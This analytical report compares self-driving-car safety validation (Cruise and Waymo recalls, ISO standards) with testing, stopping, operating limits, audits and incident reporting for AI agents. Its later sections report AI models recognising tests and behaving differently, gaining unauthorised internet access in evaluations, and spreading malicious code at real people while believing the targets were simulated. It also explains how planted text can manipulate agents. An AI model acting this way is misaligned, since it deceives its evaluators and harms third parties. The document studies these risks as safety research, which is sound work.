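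Test driving was unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise estimated in its recall that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher frequency, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of at least one such collision. But engineers could have anticipated the problem, because people getting trapped under cars is a known danger.

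Cruise's reporting also failed. Its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. An authority that relies on a company's summary needs the right to see the recordings behind it, and the EU text grants that right.

### School buses: a new release and an old feature

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

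Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, and moved off to clear the road.

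Anyone who learns to drive in America learns the rule about stopping for school buses, so engineers already knew about this scenario. The weak point was the argument that changing one part of the software would not affect the rest of the car's behaviour. Repeating the school bus tests on the new release could have exposed the problem, but only if the tests continued until the bus had retracted its arm, because the car would have passed a test that ended once it had stopped.

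Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and updated every car between 5 and 17 November. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report, and the school district in Austin documented 19 cases. None of the cases covered by the recall involved a collision, so the crash reporting order would not have revealed them. They also would not have been critical occurrences under the EU text.

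The update did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from federal accident investigators at the NTSB, does not yet give a probable cause. But the sequence shows that a manufacturer also has to validate its remote staff. If assistants answered one such query in 1,000 wrongly and the fleet sent 100 a day, a car would wrongly get permission to pass a bus about every ten days.

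Five human drivers passed the same bus. When Waymo's safety board decided on the recall, it also considered how often people do this. Such figures help estimate the added risk, but they are a poor standard because a careful and competent driver would have waited.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

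### Freeway construction: a repair that did not hold

Waymo's cars began carrying passengers on freeways around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2025. The following year they repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cases in Phoenix of cars passing ramp closure signs and entering planned construction zones |
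| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October – 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, without a remedy |

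In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two causes for the spring incidents. The software did not always recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the zone. The June update addressed both and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

The autumn incidents suggest that the repair worked for closures like those in the spring but did not generalise well enough. On 5 November three cars entered a closure on Route 101. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.

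Lane closures are foreseeable, so a manufacturer that includes freeways in its ODD must ensure that the car can either drive safely through roadworks or recognise them early enough to stay out. The highway scenarios in ISO 34502 would not have helped much with this, because they combine permanent road layouts with the movements of other vehicles and leave out temporary changes such as a row of cones.

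The incidents also came in clusters, whereas ISO 21448's validation targets assume that failures are independent. All 13 spring incidents happened on three days, and at least six of the 11 autumn incidents happened on two days.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This is weak evidence of low risk, because eleven entries without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision in almost one entry in four. California's motor vehicle department called the driving an "imminent hazard" because of the workers and equipment in these zones, and the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The department was right not to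 wait for an injury. Waymo's good crash record on city streets includes no freeway miles, so it does not contradict the ban.

Better information about closures would help. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement*, local emergency officials can send companies a temporary zone that their vehicles must leave or avoid. This depends on someone entering the zone in time, so a car still has to recognise cones that a crew has just put out.

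### Second reactions and temporary rules

Several of these failures began after the car had reacted correctly. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled over with a person underneath it. Waymo's cars stopped for school buses, then moved off when children might still cross. The other recall of November 2026 followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed a police officer at an intersection until something briefly hid the officer from view, though the officer's instruction still applied. In each case the car needed to keep accounting for something it could no longer see or had misjudged. Tests should therefore continue after the car first brakes, until the danger is over.

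Other failures occurred where a temporary condition overrode the usual road layout or rules. Waymo's cars had trouble with floods as well as with cones and closed ramps. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that slowed for a flooded lane on faster roads but did not stop. A large fleet encounters such conditions often, even though they are rare on any one street.

Combinations are harder to cover. A catalogue of 30 hazards and temporary conditions has 435 pairs, few enough for engineers to simulate each at many settings, but 4,060 groups of three. Testing pairs might have exposed the problem in a car that entered a construction zone to avoid another hazard. The Cruise crash involved a longer chain of events, and adding another scenario would probably have worked less well than a general rule that the car stays still after any impact that might involve a person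 until someone has checked. This rule would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily, but that is a minor harm compared with dragging someone.

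## Operating limits, scenario catalogues and human benchmarks for other AI agents

Like automated cars, drones, walking robots and software agents act without a person approving every step. Software agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, a code repository or a payment system. Researchers and regulators have already applied parts of the scenario-based validation method for cars to all three.

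*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed defining operational design domains (ODDs) for AI systems in general. Most audits examined a model's general properties without specifying where it would be used, and Khlaaf argued that the number of possible uses made the risk impossible to assess. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general.

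Later proposals are more specific. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an ODD for agents built on language models that covers the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, context such as the time of day, who has authorised what, and social norms such as privacy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, applies the ODD from automated driving to agents in banks. Because these agents can do a much wider range of things than a self-driving car, it also specifies how much they do without a person, which actions they may and may not take, and which controls contain them.

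Official guidance for drones already includes this approach. *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), published by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, calls for an assessment of each planned operation, not only the aircraft. An operator therefore needs more evidence to fly the same drone over a city than over a test range.

### Limits on tools, data and actions

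An ODD is useful for a car because sensors can check most of the ODD's conditions, and because a car that leaves its ODD can usually reduce the danger by stopping. An ODD for a software agent specifies permitted tools, data, users and actions instead of roads and weather. Hsu and colleagues describe, for example, a coding agent that may read code, run tests and open a pull request (a proposed change for a person to review), but may not merge the change, deploy software, read secrets or alter access rights.

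Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, mainly by how hard they are to reverse. An internal note is reversible, a message to a customer is hard to take back, and a payment is irreversible. Judged only by its actions, an agent that reads files without supervision is less risky than one that prepares a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. By the same reasoning, a shop could hold each refund for a day before paying it, so that staff can still cancel a wrong one.

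Operating limits are easier to enforce on software agents than on cars. A company can withhold the password that an agent would need to deploy code, and that limit works even if the agent fails to recognise it, whereas nobody can keep fog off a motorway. The company has to set such limits separately for each deployment, because an action that is one agent's job may be outside another's role, as *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out.

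Other limits depend on the meaning of a request, so withholding a password is not enough to enforce them. Hsu and colleagues expect a market research agent to refuse work on margin calls, which are demands that an investor put up more money. The agent has to recognise such a request however the user words it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains why this is difficult for any AI system. Developers give the system an approximate model of its ODD, so it can misjudge cases near the ODD's boundary.

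Better detection can also overload the people who review the alerts. Suppose one request in 200 is outside an agent's limits, and the agent recognises 98% of these but also stops for 1% of ordinary requests. Out of 10,000 requests, it will refer 49 of the 50 that are outside its limits to a person, along with about 100 ordinary ones. About two in three alerts are then false, and reviewers may start approving everything. Hsu and colleagues would check for this by occasionally inserting wrong proposals, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

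### What corresponds to pulling over

The engineering society SAE uses "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state a car should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that this concept is based on the assumption that less motion means less risk.

A two-legged robot falls over if someone cuts its power. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, therefore use an emergency stop that steers the robot into a stable standing pose. Whether this works depends on what the robot is doing at the time. They call a state safely stoppable if the robot has at least a chosen probability of reaching the pose from it without a fall or a forbidden collision. They simulated stops from many states, concentrating on those near the boundary between stoppable and unstoppable, and trained a neural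 network to predict the outcome so that the robot can stop while it is still safe to do so.

Safety standards for self-balancing robots are still incomplete. BSI, the British standards body, noted that existing ISO standards did not cover industrial robots of this kind. ISO's committee draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* would cover them, but only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access.

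Stopping partway through a task can also be unsafe for software agents. If an agent stops after paying a refund but before recording it, a colleague may pay the customer again. *ARC-2* (2026) treats stopping as a risk decision in its own right and describes a graded response. The system first continues under tighter limits, then carries its current action through to a safe intermediate state, and then asks a qualified person to take over. If nobody does so in time, it makes a controlled stop. It makes an emergency stop only for breaches of hard safety limits. Developers could test this by halting an agent after each step of a task and checking whether a person could take over without causing a loss.

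EASA's drone rules add a buffer, called the contingency volume, around the volume for normal flight. A drone that enters the buffer has to return or land safely. If it reaches the outer edge, the crew starts emergency procedures, which can include ending the flight. A shop could copy this by letting its AI agent pay refunds of up to €100 on its own, requiring a person's approval for refunds between €100 and €200, and having the payment system block anything larger.

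Handing over to a person should be easier for many software agents than for cars. UN Regulation 157 gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond. A California rule that starts on 1 January will give businesses 15 minutes to try to connect a customer with a person, or else call back (PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026)). A refund can usually wait that long, but an agent that blocks fraudulent card payments has to act sooner, so it needs a safe default that works without a person.

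### A refund agent, from description to test case

Amazon's cloud division now sells customer-service agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). The three levels of detail that engineers use to describe a cut-in also work for such an agent, though this application to refunds is an invented example.

| Level | The refund |
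|---|---|
| Functional | A customer who has already received a partial refund returns the item and asks for all the money back, and the payment system is slow to confirm |
| Logical | Price €5–500; earlier refund 0–100% of the price; 0–60 days since delivery; item not sent, in transit or received; confirmation after 0.1–60 s; request clear, vague or angry |
| Concrete | Jacket for €80; €30 already refunded; delivered 12 days ago; item received; confirmation after 45 s; the customer writes, "I want my full refund" |

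If the shop's policy allows the return, the agent should refund €50 once. It could instead refund €80 because it took "full refund" literally, or refund €50 twice because it retried after 30 seconds without a confirmation. The double refund fits the pattern of ISO 21448 because the payment system is slow but not broken. The slow reply is the triggering condition, and the functional insufficiency is that the agent treats a missing confirmation as a failed payment.

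A tester can judge the result from the shop's accounts without interpreting the conversation. The test should continue after the first payment, because the second payment causes the loss. The tester also has to repeat each case, because an agent may respond differently to the same request. Five prices, four earlier refunds, six delivery dates, three return states, four delays and three tones give 4,320 combinations. Running each ten times takes 43,200 conversations.

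Testing at regular steps is less informative here than for braking, because the result can change abruptly between two steps. An agent that handles returns correctly after 29 and 31 days may still get day 30 wrong if it misreads "within 30 days". Small changes in wording can also matter, and wording has no natural scale to divide into steps. Testers should therefore add cases at every limit in the policy and phrase each request in several ways.

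*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* describes a similar procedure. In this 2026 benchmark, a language model writes reusable templates that specify the customer's aim, the starting and target states, the expected tool use and the success criteria. It then fills the templates with synthetic customers, some of them frustrated or vague. The researchers generated 1,800 candidates and selected 500 from those that another model could turn into a conversation. This filter removes broken test cases, but it may also remove confusing ones that real customers would cause.

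Automation makes scenarios easy to produce. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tests agents on 1,072 generated scenarios, with 67 in each of 16 risk categories. Because every category has equal weight regardless of how often its risks arise, the share of failures does not estimate risk, just as it does not for a grid of cut-in scenarios.

### Open-ended tasks and changing deployments

The main objection to a catalogue for software agents is that they lack two things that made the car catalogue possible. First, physics limits the ways vehicles can approach one another, which allowed the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) to derive 58 patterns, but nobody can derive a complete list of what a customer might write or a web page might contain. Second, records of how often cut-ins happen will still be roughly accurate next year, whereas an agent with a new tool may face tasks that never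 came up before.

The objection about physics is weaker for narrow deployments. Suppose the refund agent has only three tools, for looking up orders, paying refunds and calling a person. Customers can still write anything, but the agent can do harm in only a few ways. It can pay the wrong amount, pay twice, pay someone who is not entitled to the money, refuse a refund that is due, or reveal another customer's data. For each outcome, engineers can ask what could cause it when the agent reads the request, decides or acts, much as JAMA did with the driving task.

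This approach does not extend to an agent with a general browser or unrestricted access to a computer, because its possible actions are almost as varied as its inputs. For such an agent, a catalogue can collect known failures but can't support a claim of coverage. Companies that want to claim coverage should split the work among agents with fewer tools. They also have to test those agents together, because Hsu and colleagues warn that several agents can jointly carry out an action that none could perform alone.

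Usage logs can supply the missing frequencies. They are more complete than traffic recordings, because a shop's system records every request, while instrumented cars record only a small sample of traffic. A shop with 10,000 refund requests a day collects 300,000 in a month, and the requests that its human staff handled provide data before the agent starts work. If a partial refund coincides with a slow confirmation in one request in 5,000, and the agent then pays twice in one case in 20, the shop can expect one double payment every ten days.

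But the logs come from one shop under past conditions. Customers may write differently to a machine, and those who discover that angry messages get faster refunds will send more of them. A new returns policy also changes the mix of requests. Hsu and colleagues deal with such changes by letting the claim about an agent expire. In their examples, it lasts a month, or until the model, the tools or the controls change materially. Monthly renewal is realistic only if the company can rerun most of its tests automatically.

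### The competent professional as a benchmark

A reference driver for cars is defined by a few measurable quantities, such as reaction time and braking force, but a competent refund clerk can't be reduced to numbers in the same way. Many refund requests don't need a human model, because the shop's policy determines the right answer, just as the cut-in formula does for some collisions. The human benchmark matters where the policy leaves room for judgement, such as when a customer says a parcel arrived damaged.

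A company could build this benchmark without a model by having three experienced clerks each decide the same 1,000 past requests, without time pressure and without seeing one another's answers. Where all three agree, a different answer from the agent counts as an avoidable error. Where they disagree, their answers show how much discretion a competent person has, and the agent should not fail for taking either side. Clerks can agree and still be wrong, a weakness this method shares with models fitted to ordinary drivers. If all three distrust customers from a certain district, the benchmark will include their prejudice.

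A company can also use its programming records to compare how often it has to undo code changes written by agents and by people. The comparison is fair only if both had equally difficult tasks, but managers probably give agents the easier ones at first.

EASA uses a human benchmark without modelling a pilot, by setting limits intended to keep the risk to uninvolved people no higher than that from manned aviation. On the ground, the limit is fewer than one death per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions, it is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots avoid each other mainly by sight, and one per billion where air traffic control separates them. EASA can set such limits because deaths are well defined and rarely go unreported. It leaves out damage to critical infrastructure, partly because countries judge that harm differently. Harm from software agents is often hard to count in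 the same way. A wrong refund, a leaked address and a broken program have no common unit, so a company would need a separate benchmark for each.

The comparison with a professional fails when an agent works much faster than any person. Suppose a clerk handles ten payment requests an hour and an agent handles 5,000, and both misread a new policy and so mishandle 2% of requests. If a manager notices after four hours, the clerk will have made about one wrong payment and the agent 400. Even with a lower error rate than a careful clerk, an agent can therefore cause a much larger loss before anyone intervenes.

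An agent's errors are also less independent than those of human clerks, because 200 copies of an agent share the same blind spot. The clusters of Waymo incidents showed this for cars. An agent that passes the human benchmark for single decisions therefore still needs a limit on total harm. Hsu and colleagues' controls include caps on the value, number and speed of transactions, which a shop can set based on how much it could afford to lose before someone notices.

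Some jobs have no human counterpart. No clerk, for example, could approve or decline a card payment within milliseconds. For such jobs, the benchmark has to be the software that did the work before, or a level of loss that the people affected would accept.

### Hostile text needs a different model

A web page can contain text planted to manipulate agents that read it, such as a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger. ISO 21448 and ISO 34502 do not cover such attacks, and EASA's method for drones also excludes security. Hsu and colleagues include hidden instructions among their test scenarios, but leave assessing the adequacy of an agent's cybersecurity to other frameworks.

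An AI agent's tendency to treat text it reads as an instruction can fall inside or outside the scope of ISO 21448, depending on whether the writer intended harm. For example, an agent might read "cancel your order here" on an ordinary help page and cancel the order. The sentence is then a triggering condition, which the standard covers. It would be an attack, outside the standard's scope, if a fraudster had written it to make the agent cancel the order.

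The distinction matters because the risk calculation for cars multiplies how often a situation occurs by how often the system then fails. Suppose a certain phrase makes the refund agent pay without checking the order once in 1,000 attempts. If customers use the phrase by accident once in 100,000 requests, the agent will make this mistake once in 100 million requests, which looks negligible. But a fraudster who discovers the phrase can send it 5,000 times and has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

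Carmakers can more easily treat attacks separately, because fooling a car's camera usually requires putting something on or beside a road. An agent that reads email or web pages takes in text from strangers all day, and one planted page can reach every copy of the agent. Leaving hostile inputs out of the main safety analysis would therefore omit much more of the risk for such an agent than it would for a car.

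Security engineers start from what an attacker could achieve, even if the attack would rarely happen by chance. Khlaaf distinguishes between protecting the surroundings from the system (safety) and protecting the system from hostile surroundings (security), but notes that a safety analysis can treat a threat as a kind of hazard. Engineers would assume that an attacker controls every word the refund agent reads from outside, and then limit the damage. The payment system could send refunds only to the card that paid for the order, cap each refund at the purchase price, and cap total refunds at €20,000 an hour. If staff notice an attack within two hours, the shop loses at most €40,000 in refunds, whatever the attacker wrote. These limits don't protect customers' addresses, so the shop would need separate limits on access to data.

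A low failure rate in thousands of random tests is weak evidence that such a limit holds, because one way around the payment system's checks is enough to disprove it. Hsu and colleagues apply this standard to platforms on which companies build many agents, and recommend testing the platforms by trying to break the limits. The approach suits a refund agent, which can do its job under tight restrictions. It is much harder to apply to a personal assistant that has to read strangers' messages, see private documents and send replies, because an attacker could misuse the permissions that make it useful.

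## Credible tests, safety cases and incident reports for other AI agents

A shop will test its refund agent mostly on simulated customers, much as carmakers test mostly in simulators. The EU requires carmakers to document a simulator's purpose and limits, how its results compare with real tests, and how uncertain those results are. Published evaluations of AI agents include this information much less consistently.

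### Scoring, isolation and realism

A test can give the wrong result even if the simulated customers are realistic. Zhu and colleagues examined widely used agent tests in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), including τ-bench, in which some airline customers ask for things that the airline's rules forbid. The correct outcome in those cases is an unchanged database, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. A refund test that checks only the shop's accounts has the same weakness whenever no refund is due. The shop should also check what the agent told the customer, and report the score of a do-nothing agent alongside its own agent's score.

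The description of a test environment can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A handbook of the kind the EU requires for vehicle simulators might have contained the same error. Testers of AI agents should therefore state the limits of the test environment and also verify them before each run, for example by trying to reach an outside address.

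The duty to store results and trace them to a version of the simulator applies unchanged to other AI agents. Anthropic could check for incidents only because it had stored transcripts, the records of individual runs. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It later found the fourth in a set that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

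Comparing tests with real use is harder. OpenAI added new safeguards and replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had previously taken actions its developers did not want. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. Like replaying a recorded drive in a vehicle simulator, this is useful for checking a repair, but replaying known failures provides little evidence about failures that nobody has noticed.

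The safety margin for a simulated braking delay does not transfer to an agent that issues refunds. Engineers can measure the gap between simulator and track in hundredths of a second, but a refund is either right or wrong, so a shop has to compare failure rates in simulation and real use. That takes far more data than the 20 track runs in the braking example. If the agent issued a duplicate refund in 2 of every 1,000 simulated cases and 6 of every 1,000 comparable real ones, the shop would need about 3,900 cases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

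More realistic tests can be more dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest evaluations, then tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. Carmakers can test emergency braking with real brakes and a foam dummy on a closed track. For an agent that can attack computers, the closest equivalent is a sealed copy of the internet, which is less realistic. A refund agent is easier to test because staff can pose as customers and return real goods.

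### When a model recognises the test

Even a realistic test can mislead if the model suspects it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In one test, UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also said its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them.

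A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it would in ordinary use. In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic therefore looked for evidence that test awareness affected the model's behavior. It found internal signs that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company does not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without those figures, readers cannot correct the test results for it.

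How often an agent recognises tests greatly affects how much they can reveal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent misbehaves in one real task in 1,000, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 300 of 3,000 test tasks would be informative, and the agent would have a 74% chance of passing them all, compared with 5% if it recognised none. Lowering that chance from 74% to 5% would take 30,000 tasks. If the agent recognised every test, no number of tasks would expose the misbehaviour.

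The problem also complicates comparisons between models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. If greater awareness explains the better scores, they would be weak evidence of how the newer models behave in use.

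Carmakers have faced a similar problem, though people caused it deliberately. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting almost half a million diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signals such as steering movements, speed and air pressure. The emission controls worked fully on the test bench, but on the road the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on roads with portable measuring equipment.

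The EU was already preparing on-road emissions tests before the scandal, and it made them compulsory for new car types from September 2017. A tester drives for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads with equipment attached to the exhaust. The rules at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later 1.43 times. A regulator could similarly limit how far an agent's failure rate in a sample of real use may exceed its rate in tests.

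On-road testing works for AI agents only with changes. A diesel engine emits nitrogen oxides throughout a drive, so one trip is informative, but an agent might do serious harm only once in a million tasks. A company would have to search a very large number of real transcripts, as Anthropic did, and get permission to read those that contain customers' data. The method does not work for actions such as an attack on a power grid, because nobody can wait for them to happen in real use.

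Another difference is that a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and no line of code contains the rule. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, and investigators could look for it in the code.

The July 2026 incident at UK AISI is evidence against relying on a model to behave well in both tests and real use because it cannot tell them apart. Mythos 5 tried to spread malicious code through software that real people used. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They also found that it frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even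 if the model seems to believe it is in a simulation. This makes sense because a false belief that nobody real is involved does not protect the people the model attacks. A good result deserves less weight if the model recognises the test.

### Safety cases that begin before training

Vehicle safety cases support a decision about a finished product. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation earlier, before any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a long-term goal and thinks the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

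OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, models run in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An assessor could check the 35-second claim by timing a halt, much as a vehicle assessor measures stopping distance.

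Claims about what a model tends to do are harder to check. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, will examine four such claims at OpenAI. The claims are that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that none has occurred in internal use, and that the model's reasoning would reveal it. These claims depend on one another. If the reasoning would not reveal subversion, the absence of known cases in internal use is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

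In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' unintended behaviour was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument based on limited capabilities has to be made again for every stronger model, unlike an argument about a vehicle's brakes, which can remain valid for years.

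The METR review and Apollo's plan suggest that a safety case's structure of claims, arguments and evidence also works for an AI model, but the developer has to write the case before training and revise it as the model becomes more capable. A shop that uses a model for refunds can write a narrower case, closer to a carmaker's, because the shop controls the agent's tools and knows its tasks.

Auditing a safety management system carries over to other AI agents with fewer changes. OpenAI already has a governance framework that covers its duties under California and EU law and draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor could check whether staff follow the framework, but as with carmakers, a sound process would not guarantee a safe product.

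### Assessors who cannot refuse approval

AI developers have recently let outside assessors into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The terms of this access differ from a vehicle authority's powers in several ways.

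| | Vehicle approval authority in the EU | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Law | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company |
| Access | Required documents, underlying data and physical tests | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, evaluations and safety case documents; OpenAI decides on more |
| Effect of a bad finding | Can refuse approval | Can publish it | Can publish it, except for models used only internally |
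| Company's influence on the report | No veto over the decision | No veto, but can require some redactions | Can request redactions of non-public information |

METR has six people at Anthropic, who use company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Even with such access, redactions can remove much of the evidence from a published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning.

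Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. Transluce accepts no payment, so in one respect it is more independent than car-testing organisations, which manufacturers usually pay.

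Critics consider the OpenAI programme too restricted. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Restricting contact with staff is a serious limitation because they often know about undocumented problems.

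AI developers are therefore already audited with the methods used for vehicles, and in some cases the assessors see more than a vehicle authority would. But the assessors lack a vehicle authority's power to refuse approval. A company cannot credibly give them that power by contract if it can also end the contract, so a law is needed. The EU's AI Act partly meets this need, since the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it, but a provider needs no approval before release. OpenAI supports mandatory national rules in the United States, as well as California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. UK AISI is not seeking to impose requirements and prefers to develop best practice with industry (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

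### What counts as an incident, and out of how many

California's law on advanced AI (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act both require developers to report incidents. The AI Act column below covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning the most capable ones.

| | EU rule for driverless vehicles | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Collisions above a set severity, and some failures without a collision | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | Injury or death from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of the model; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk |
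| Deadline | Without delay, one month or yearly, depending on the event | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for a first report under a voluntary code | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Denominator | Hours or kilometres, in the yearly report | None | None |

Definitions of AI incidents depend mostly on harm, so they miss many warnings. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends expanding the definitions to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Singer, Bateman and colleagues point out in *Trust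 but Verify* (2026) that California's choices may also influence other governments.

The vehicle rule already covers some near misses, such as driving outside the ODD. The equivalent for an agent is an action outside its permitted limits. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, similarly defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if it causes no harm.

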